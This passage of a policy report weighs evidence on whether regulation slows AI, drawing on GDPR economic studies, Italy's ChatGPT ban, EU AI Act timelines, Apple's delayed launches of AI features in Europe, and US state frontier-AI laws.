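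The chairmen compared Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they warned that AI models would be even harder to trace and could take months to replace. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms, although it may lose access to newer versions.

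The committees' warning about hacking is stronger. An American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then five months old. The committees said that removing most of the Chinese model's safeguards would cost about $4,400. The chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume China was safely six months behind in such areas. But five months is close to six, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in cybersecurity was slightly longer. A lag of that length may be too short to be safe, but the September result doesn't show that it has disappeared.

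The committees are not neutral. The House Select Committee on China announced the findings of the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The investigators also consulted American frontier developers, whose products compete with free Chinese ones. The chairmen attributed much of China's progress to distillation, but they conceded that American developers offered no open-weight model with the same mix of price and performance. They recommended a national effort to build one, along with limits on Chinese models in federal contract work and critical infrastructure. In this case, rivalry with China became a reason for more rules on AI use.

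The claim that 80% of American startups use Chinese base models seems far too high for all startups, since many pay for a closed model. If a quarter of startups used open-weight models and 80% of those chose Chinese ones, the overall share would be 20%. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes the 80% figure to a rough estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

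### Does wide use produce better models?

Luong argues that China's approach reinforces itself through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a Chinese developer publishes a model, thousands of people adapt it, and the developer and its rivals learn from the results. In the physical loop, factories install small specialised models, which generate data about real production, and engineers use that data to improve the models. The physical loop needs few advanced chips, so US export controls barely affect it.

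The digital loop clearly exists. By the end of 2025, developers had built more than 100,000 models from Qwen, and Alibaba has since claimed more than 300,000. Chinese companies also build on each other's work. DeepSeek, for instance, used a Qwen model to make a smaller version of R1.

Luong has much less evidence for the physical loop. The main example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI improved inspections, cut repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. This doesn't show that the data improved anyone's next model. To show that, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without such data. Epoch AI's index shows no sign of faster Chinese progress, but it doesn't test factory inspection, so the effect might not show up there.

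China's own rules also hinder AI developers. Luong notes that the data security law limits what apps such as WeChat can share with them, and that censors keep deleting Chinese web pages. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, complained in the People's Daily that high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

Congress set up the commission to examine the security risks of economic ties with China, so its staff are more likely to look for Chinese strengths than for reasons to be less concerned. Luong does, however, describe the obstacles.

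### Robots

China's lead in the physical economy looks largest in robotics. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and nine times as many as American factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Germany installed fewer than 25,000, or 41% of the EU's total, which implies about 60,000 for the EU as a whole.

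The ranking reverses when the federation counts robots per worker. For 2024, it found 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China, as I-Connect007 reported, and 449 in Germany. The United States was also ahead of China.

| Measure | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | about 60,000 (EU) |
| Change from 2024 | +20% | +12% | −11% (EU) |
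| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | 166 | 204 (North America) | 267 (Western Europe) |

Each row compares comparable figures, except that the last uses wider regions, taken from the federation's figures for 2024. The rows differ because China has an enormous number of factory workers and started automating later. Installations measure how fast a country is adding robots, and robots per worker measures how automated its factories already are. China is behind on robots per worker but is adding robots quickly, while Europe is in roughly the opposite position.

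Robot installations are only a loose guide to AI use, since many industrial robots repeat fixed movements. The yearly numbers also follow investment in a few industries. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that Chinese car makers installed 38% more robots in 2025, while installations in the food industry fell by 37% after rising 86% the year before. The federation represents robot makers, among others, and its president works for one, so its growth forecasts deserve more suspicion than its counts of past installations.

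### Behind at the frontier, ahead in use

Chinese models can trail the frontier by several months and still lead in downloads, because many customers don't need the best model. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but Luong gives their prices as $1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens, respectively. A company that wants its support calls summarised has little reason to pay extra for a model that is better at difficult mathematics.

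Ding's diffusion deficit no longer seems to apply to chatbots, which more than 700 million Chinese people use. It is unclear whether the deficit still applies to companies. The 30% figure for larger manufacturers doesn't measure how deeply they use AI, and the low number of robots per worker suggests that many Chinese factories have yet to adopt a lot of older technology. Ding's theory is ultimately about productivity, which can stay flat for years after people start using a new tool.

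Europe's own models are far behind the frontier, but European firms can rent American models or download Chinese ones, except where developers delay a launch in Europe. A region can be slow to add new machines and still use more of them per worker than its rivals, as Western Europe does with robots. If European rules or distrust of AI hold Europe back, it may be mainly by slowing firms' adoption of foreign models, which tests of European models would not detect.

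## Statistical studies of regulation and innovation

Economists have tested whether European rules slow firms down, mostly by studying rules not written for AI. They have most closely studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after its adoption. The GDPR restricts what organisations may do with personal data and gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data. Violators risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. The law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, which makes its effects hard to isolate.

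### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change in a similar group that it doesn't cover. Take these imaginary numbers of monthly deals between investors and startups:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (rule applies) | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| United States (no rule) | 200 | 240 | +20% |

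A simple before-and-after comparison would blame the rule for a 10% fall. But if European deals would otherwise have grown by 20%, as American ones did, there would have been 120 a month, and 90 is 25% fewer than that. Economists usually do the calculation in logarithms:

effect = (ln 90 − ln 100) − (ln 240 − ln 200) = −0.29

This is the same 25% fall, because e^−0.29 is about 0.75.

The calculation works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the rule, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. They can't test it directly, so they check whether the groups moved together in the years before the rule. Even if they did, something else may have happened at the same time as the rule, such as an American tax cut. Firms may also have reacted before the rule took effect, which distorts the "before" figures. The result also depends on whether growth is measured in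 number of deals or in percentages. American deals rose by 40 a month. If European deals would also have risen by 40, rather than by 20%, the shortfall is 36%.

The estimate is also accurate only if the rule doesn't affect the comparison group. The GDPR binds American companies with European customers, so it may have held back some American startups, which would make its estimated effect on Europe too small. The estimate will be too large if investors respond by moving their money to America. Suppose that without the rule, deals would have grown by 10% in both places, to 110 in Europe and 220 in America, and that the rule made investors move 20 deals from Europe to America. That produces the 90 and 240 in the table. The rule has then reduced Europe's deals by 18% rather than the estimated 25%, and it hasn't reduced the total for the West.

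### Fewer deals for European startups

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, used records of investments in technology startups from 2014 to 2019 to compare the EU with the United States and with a group of other countries that included China, India and Israel. After the GDPR took effect, EU startups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones. The effect was largest in the first six months, and some of it lasted into 2019. Their original article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018.

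Investors from outside the EU pulled back most:

| Investor's home | Fall in number of deals | Fall in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| Same country as the startup | 12.1% | 28.1% |

Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors know better than foreign ones how local regulators will enforce the law. An investor in California may find it easier to back a startup at home than to work out what a German regulator will object to.

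The United States cut its corporate tax rate at the start of 2018, which could have encouraged American deals and made Europe look worse by comparison. But comparing Europe with the other countries gave a similarly large effect, so the tax cut is unlikely to be the main explanation. European and American deals had also followed similar trends before 2016.

Something else could have hurt all European startups in 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses triple differences to account for this, adding a comparison between industries that rely heavily on personal data and industries that don't. A weak European economy should hurt both, but a privacy law should mainly hurt the data-heavy industries. In those industries in Europe, financing rounds with US investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the rest,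 which makes the GDPR a more convincing explanation. But such rounds are rare. Only about 1.3% of the deals in the earlier data had no investor from the EU or the startup's own country, so a 19% fall in them would barely affect the total.

Some of the money that investors withheld from Europe may have gone to American startups instead. Jia and colleagues point out that a country that usually invests abroad may keep more money at home when other countries tighten their rules. If so, the 26.1% figure overstates Europe's loss, and the GDPR may have helped some American developers.

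### A third of the apps disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. Arrivals were still low when the data ended, more than a year after the GDPR took effect.

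The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of total usage. The loss of new apps mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

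Janßen and colleagues compared apps before and after the GDPR took effect because they couldn't find a group of apps unaffected by it. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figures ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers interpreted this as a worldwide effect of the GDPR, but the figures would be much the same if the GDPR had had little to do with the disappearances.

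Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) thought Google's own policy was a more likely cause of the fall in apps than the GDPR. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove apps that didn't meet newer technical standards, the store's first big clean-up in ten years. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 on a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect. There was no similar drop in Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps.

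Janßen and colleagues found that apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave Google's store in the first quarter as other apps (29.7% against 15.6%). The GDPR could explain this, but Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The evidence on new apps is better, because their number also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's removals can't explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The GDPR probably did discourage new apps, but without a comparison group it's impossible to say whether it caused all of the 47% drop or a small part of it.

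### Less data, slightly higher costs

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, measured how firms' use of computers changed, using records from a large provider of cloud computing (rented storage and processing power). They compared about 16,300 European firms with 16,400 American ones from July 2015 to March 2020, matching them by industry and cloud use before the GDPR.

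| Effect on EU firms relative to US firms | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | −12.9% | −25.7% |
| Computing | −7.8% | −15.4% |

These are differences in logarithms, so the true second-year falls are about 23% and 14%. The falls are relative to American firms, so European firms' storage may have kept growing, only more slowly.

The two groups had followed the same trend before the GDPR. European firms may have moved their data to another provider or to their own machines, but Demirer and colleagues found similar results for firms that used only one provider, and for startups, which rarely own many servers. The researchers left out companies with data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, so the results don't cover big multinationals.

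The fall of about a quarter in stored data cost firms relatively little. Demirer and colleagues modelled how firms combine data with computing and other inputs, and estimated that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive. Data accounts for only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing together, so that combined cost rose by 3.9%. Because firms also spend money on wages, buildings and much else, total production costs rose by only 0.6% for software firms and less than 0.1% for manufacturers, or about €18 billion a year across the industries studied. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer, and any innovation the GDPR prevented.

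### The benefits that the estimates leave out

These studies measure the losses caused by the GDPR but not the benefits lawmakers passed it for. If a company stops collecting its customers' locations, it stores less data, and the study counts that as a loss. It doesn't count the customers' gain in privacy or the harm avoided when hackers break in and there is no location data to steal.

Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR. The share of new apps asking for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend. They also accept that privacy can be valuable to society even if users don't appreciate it when choosing an app. Economists have no agreed way to put a price on that value, so the studies can't show whether the GDPR did more harm than good.

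### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban gave economists a natural experiment, because Italian programmers lost access to ChatGPT over a weekend while those in neighbouring countries kept it.

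Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Output here means releases, the finished versions of programs. On an average day, 2.4% of users with an employer or other affiliation published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Other measures of these users' work didn't change significantly, nor did any measure for users without an affiliation, so only one of the eight estimates for those two days was significant. If the ban had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

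Many Italians apparently got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user seem to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. By the end of the week they were almost back to normal, presumably because people had found what they needed. The use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by more than 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers had lost time because they were looking for workarounds, not because they couldn't work without ChatGPT.

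A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 programmers, comparing those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. About 23% of users produced something on a typical day, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 4% in that share or a rise of up to about 9%.

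Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced programmers seem to have closed slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and other open tasks). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, though ChatGPT may also have distracted them. These effects disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the ban had happened a week earlier or in the same season of 2022.

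A third study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Together, the studies suggest that the ban did modest and brief damage, if any. But it was a weak test of the harm a ban can do, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working. ChatGPT was also much worse at programming in 2023 than the models of 2026, so a ban on all AI coding tools today could do far more harm. The authority restricted the use of a finished product, so the episode isn't evidence of how rules affect the companies that build frontier models.

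### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on many new obligations when they reach 50 employees. They must, for example, set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and less reason to invent something that would make it grow.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen looked for this effect in patents in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. The study covered 182,347 firms, according to IDP's summary, *Regulation and Innovation*. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms that stay at 49 might be less ambitious, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when their export markets suddenly grew. Firms usually innovated more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below 50 employees.

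Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, while the dip below 50 employees is visible in the data. In an article for ThePrint, they added that the rules could still be worth having if society values job security highly enough.

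The rules discouraged minor inventions but had no effect on patents that were highly cited or unusually original. If a small improvement takes a firm from 49 employees to 51, the new obligations can cancel the gain, but they hardly matter to a firm that grows to 500 after a breakthrough. If AI laws worked the same way, they would hold back small improvements by small developers more than new frontier models. But Griffith and Macartney, whom Aghion and colleagues cite, compared multinationals' patents across countries and found that strict employment protection reduced radical innovation but not minor innovation.

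### When rules prompt innovation

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that some regulations, such as environmental ones, can encourage innovation. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. For instance, a factory that has to cut its waste may discover a cheaper process that its managers had never looked for. The weak version is that well-designed rules prompt some innovation, and the strong version is that this innovation more than covers the cost of complying. Sceptics of the strong version ask why a company that wants to make money would need a regulator to show it where to find savings.

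Some studies of labour law support the weak version. As Aghion and colleagues report, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian compared US states that introduced protections against dismissal at different times, and found that innovation rose afterwards. They think employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't threaten to fire them and keep the rewards. But Autor, Kerr and Kugler studied the same legal changes and found that productivity and employment fell, which counts against the strong version.

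Rules can also change what firms invent. The French threshold pushed companies towards labour-saving technologies, as one would expect if they wanted to grow without hiring a fiftieth employee. After the GDPR, according to research that Demirer and colleagues cite, the data companies could still collect became more valuable to advertisers on average. Neither adaptation shows that the rules' benefits outweighed their burdens. An AI law might do better if compulsory testing led developers to fix faults that also annoyed their customers, but this is a hypothesis.

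### Police cameras and Chinese AI

Governments can also speed up AI development by supplying data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts with the police. Police agencies with many surveillance cameras could provide more video, and the companies they hired went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies hired by agencies with few cameras.

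This is a good comparison because both groups gained a government customer and the money and prestige that come with one, so the main difference was the data. Beraja and colleagues also used triple differences here, so companies that were better from the start shouldn't distort the result.

The mechanism is that a company can reuse data. Video that improves a system for the police can also improve one that the company sells to shops or banks. In an earlier version, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), the same economists warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may help the economy grow while it distorts innovation, takes resources from other uses and infringes civil liberties.

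China may therefore have gained an advantage in facial recognition partly because its police collect so much video. That advantage may not extend to chatbots or coding assistants, which learn mostly from text and code. Western governments could get some of the benefit without weakening privacy by sharing weather records or maps.

### From privacy law to frontier AI

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of an AI law in the EU, a US state or China on progress in frontier AI. Early research on the EU's AI Act has mostly examined whether outcomes such as new startups and medical device approvals changed after the Act was announced. That may be too soon to see a change, because investors reacted to the GDPR mainly when it took effect.

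Frontier progress is particularly hard to study with difference-in-differences. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most of the Western ones sell in Europe, so researchers lack a good comparison group that European law doesn't affect. Chinese developers are a poor substitute because they have different chips and different rules. The American frontier gains about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. A law that slowed progress by 7% would reduce the annual gain by about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Even with a perfect comparison group, researchers might need years of data to detect the difference.

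Some lessons from the GDPR apply directly to AI because AI developers must obey it too. Italy's data protection authority used it to block ChatGPT, and its limits on personal data can affect what developers train on. The GDPR also raised the cost of data more for smaller firms than for larger ones. Compliance costs $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones, according to surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues. A developer that spends $10 billion a year would use 0.7% of its budget to cover the $70 million, while a startup that spends $5 million would use about a third of its budget to cover the $1.7 million. AI laws with similar costs would hurt small companies most and could leave the frontier developers with less competition.

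These percentages don't measure how much regulation slowed AI. A 26% fall in European startup deals may have slowed AI progress by less than 1%, because American companies with mostly American investors build nearly all of the West's frontier models. European firms' lower use of cloud computing is more relevant to how quickly they adopt AI, although Demirer and colleagues' main results end in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

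AI safety laws can also delay releases, an effect the GDPR studies don't measure. The GDPR mainly made data more expensive, and a rich company can pay for that. But if a law requires a month of testing before a model's release, even a rich developer has to release a month later, unless it can run the tests while it finishes the model.

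## Case records: AI rules in Europe, the United States and China

There are too few frontier developers for a good statistical study, but the history of a single product can show whether a rule delayed it and by how long. The rules differ mainly in when the state gets involved. China makes companies register a chatbot before the public can use it. The EU makes developers document and test their models, and American states mostly make them publish their safety plans.

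Suppose a company finishes a frontier model in December 2026 and wants to offer it as a chatbot. These are its main duties under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's Interim Measures for generative AI services:

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
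| Before release | Documentation, copyright policy, risk assessment, notice to the Commission | Published safety framework and a report on the model | Security assessment and registration |
| After release | Report serious incidents, give inspectors access | Report critical incidents within 15 days | Block banned content, label AI output |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

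The thresholds are amounts of training compute. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, passes the European threshold after 29 days and the Californian one after about 290. Many models therefore fall under Europe's extra duties but not under California's law.

The penalties differ even more. Europe could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion up to €900 million. A Californian fine would be negligible for a company that size, although a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might still hurt it.

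### The AI Act, mostly postponed

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, developers who put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to meet transparency and copyright duties since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also notify the Commission and make sure the model is safe and secure.

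Developers have two weeks to send this notice once they reach the threshold or can reasonably foresee reaching it, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. A developer usually knows the size of a training run before it starts, so it can send the notice long before the model is ready. The Act doesn't require permission to release the model, but safety tests can still delay the release if they reveal a problem or start too late.

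For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Transparency rules that took effect the same day require chatbots to identify themselves as machines, deepfakes to be labelled, and AI-generated content to carry marks that software can detect (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). China has similar labelling rules.

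The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which are uses of AI that could seriously harm people's safety or rights. Most of them were due to start on the same day too, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2027, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed both. COBALT, a law firm, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit checks, education, policing and border control, a delay of 16 months.
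- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and vehicles, a delay of a year.

COBALT explains that the technical standards, the systems for checking compliance and the Commission's guidelines weren't finished. Companies would have had to comply with requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. Such uncertainty can slow a firm even before a rule applies, because the firm may later have to redesign its product.

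The amendment to the EU's AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for compliance, while those that had counted on a postponement saved the money. If firms expect another postponement in 2027, they have less reason to prepare for the new deadline.

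Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place under the amendment and that the Commission's AI Office gained a larger enforcement role. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The National Law Review warns against treating the amendment as a general retreat.

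When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of the duties on high-risk systems. For a typical system worth €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system met the rules. Together that is 5% to 9% of the system's value. A company without a quality management system would also need to set one up, at a cost of up to €330,000. That maximum is about a sixth of annual spending for a startup that spends €2 million a year, and 0.003% for a developer that spends €10 billion.

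The estimate is old and doesn't cover frontier models. Because these duties haven't started yet, their direct costs can't explain why European developers fell behind, though firms may have held back in anticipation of them.

### Three late launches

Several American products have reached Europe late. In these three cases the dispute was about privacy or competition law, not the AI Act.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Delay | Law in dispute |
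|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | April 2025 | 5 to 6 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | No date as of August 2026 | Open | Digital Markets Act |

Bard was Google's first public chatbot. In June 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's compliance with EU privacy law, said the company hadn't given it enough information about how Bard would protect Europeans' data. Google postponed the EU launch and released Bard there a month later with more privacy controls.

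Britons had been able to use Bard since March under an almost identical privacy law, because the United Kingdom had kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU. The wording of the law therefore can't fully explain the delay. The regulators were different, and perhaps so was the amount of trouble Google expected from them. Google didn't open Bard to most of the world until May, so the EU waited only two months longer than those countries.

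The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law covering very large platforms called gatekeepers, caused the longer disputes. Gatekeepers must give rivals access to the same phone operating system features that their own services get. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. For Apple, 10% of 2025 revenue would be about $42 billion.

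Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for writing, photos and notifications, came out in the United States in October 2024 and on European iPhones the following April. Apple had blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) for the delay. But the first version worked only in English, and Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that brought the features to European iPhones, so most Europeans would have had to wait until April for a version in their own language anyway.

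Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant, is a clearer case. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and said that European iPhones and iPads wouldn't get it with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple argues that regulators would force it to let any AI assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate safeguards. Apple designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants the same abilities more safely. The company proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU at once and roll out the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

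The Commission denies blocking the rollout. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, and compared granting one to a police officer letting a driver ignore the speed limit. The Commission adds in its Q&A that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law, and that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market.

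Apple's and the Commission's accounts are largely compatible. If Siri AI had launched on the first day and rivals had received equal access up to 18 months later, Apple would have had a head start. Apple calls this a phased rollout, while the Commission calls it an exemption. Apple may launch Siri AI whenever it complies, as the Commission says, but it couldn't launch on the terms it wanted, as Apple says. They disagree about whether equal access can be safe on the first day, a technical question that can't be settled from press statements.

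Apple's plans for the Mac suggest that the DMA held back Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads. Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that it was to reach European Macs on time because the DMA covers the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not the Mac's. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs too, so if either had been the obstacle, Apple should have held back the Mac version as well. The plans also weaken Apple's case a little, since they show that Apple considers Siri AI itself safe enough for Europeans and objects only to giving rivals the same access.

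Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, and Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). By 18 August there was still no date. The delay itself began in mid-September, when the new iPhone software came out, rather than in June. Even outside Europe, users had to join a waiting list.

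Google faces the same duty on Android, where it already offers its own assistant, Gemini. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that this is the first time the Commission has applied the duty to AI services. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and issued its instructions six months later. Google has until 2027 to carry them out, according to Wolters Kluwer, and has kept Gemini on European phones in the meantime. A gatekeeper with a product already on the market can keep offering it while the details are worked out, whereas Apple would have to comply from the start.

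The delay hurts European iPhone users who want Siri AI, but it may help other developers, including Mistral, if Apple eventually has to give their assistants equal access. Whether the DMA slows AI in Europe overall depends on which effect is larger, and the launch dates show only the harm to users.

### Money, markets and electricity

*The future of European competitiveness*, a 2024 report Mario Draghi wrote for the European Commission, examines why Europe lags in technology. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation, counting about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU. He also blamed a shortage of capital, a market split along national lines, and expensive energy.

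European funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds and 40% for Chinese funds, according to Draghi. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a record for a European AI company. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round six months earlier, about 20 times as much.

Regulation could explain part of Europe's funding gap, but a rough comparison leaves most of it unexplained. European startups closed about 26% fewer deals relative to American ones after the GDPR took effect, and reversing a fall of that size would raise Europe's 5% share to a little under 7%. The comparison is rough because the number of deals isn't the same as the money funds raise. Draghi pointed to other causes, such as Europe's small pension funds and European savers' preference for bank deposits.

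Fragmentation is harder to separate from regulation. A startup in Lyon that wants customers in Germany may face a different language and different tax, labour and company laws. Draghi found that about 30% of the European startups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Some of these barriers are rules, but a single set of EU rules would remove them without necessarily reducing how much is regulated. The AI Act, for example, is one law in place of what could have become 27 national ones.

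Europe's high electricity prices raise the cost of training a model only modestly. Draghi found that European companies pay two to three times as much for power as American ones. A 90-day training run on 10,000 H100 chips, each using 2.1 kilowatts including cooling, needs about 45 gigawatt-hours. That costs $3.6 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $9.1 million at 20 cents. Renting the chips at $2 an hour costs about $43 million, so the more expensive electricity adds roughly an eighth to the bill. That is a real disadvantage, but a developer can train in Norway or Texas and still sell in Paris. Slow grid connections are probably a bigger problem than price for anyone who wants to build large data centres in Europe.

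The timing alone makes it doubtful that the United States leads Europe in AI because of lighter regulation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, when Europe had no comparable model. The AI Act entered into force 17 months later, and no duty for general-purpose models applied until more than two years after GPT-4's release. Investors may have reacted to the proposed Act before it entered into force, but the American companies' advantage in money, chips and staff went back much further.

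Other countries don't fit the pattern either. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, yet its only frontier laboratory belongs to Google. China checks chatbots before release, which neither the EU nor California does, yet its models are only months behind American ones. Causation may also run partly the other way, because a government with no frontier developers at home risks less by regulating them strictly. The AI Act applies to OpenAI's models in Europe as well as Mistral's, so it can't explain the gap between the two companies unless it burdens Mistral, the smaller one, much more.

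### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and on its own assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks and what it does about them. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. It gives no official the power to approve or reject a model.

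New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual audits by independent experts from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. The audits are the largest addition, because California lets developers judge their own compliance until the attorney general investigates.

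The leading developers had already published safety frameworks and reports on their models before SB 53, so much of the law made existing practice mandatory. If a developer still assigned 50 people to the three state laws, at $400,000 each, it would spend $20 million a year, or 0.2% of a $10 billion budget. The same team would cost a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold 4% of its revenue, though a company of that size would probably manage with fewer people.

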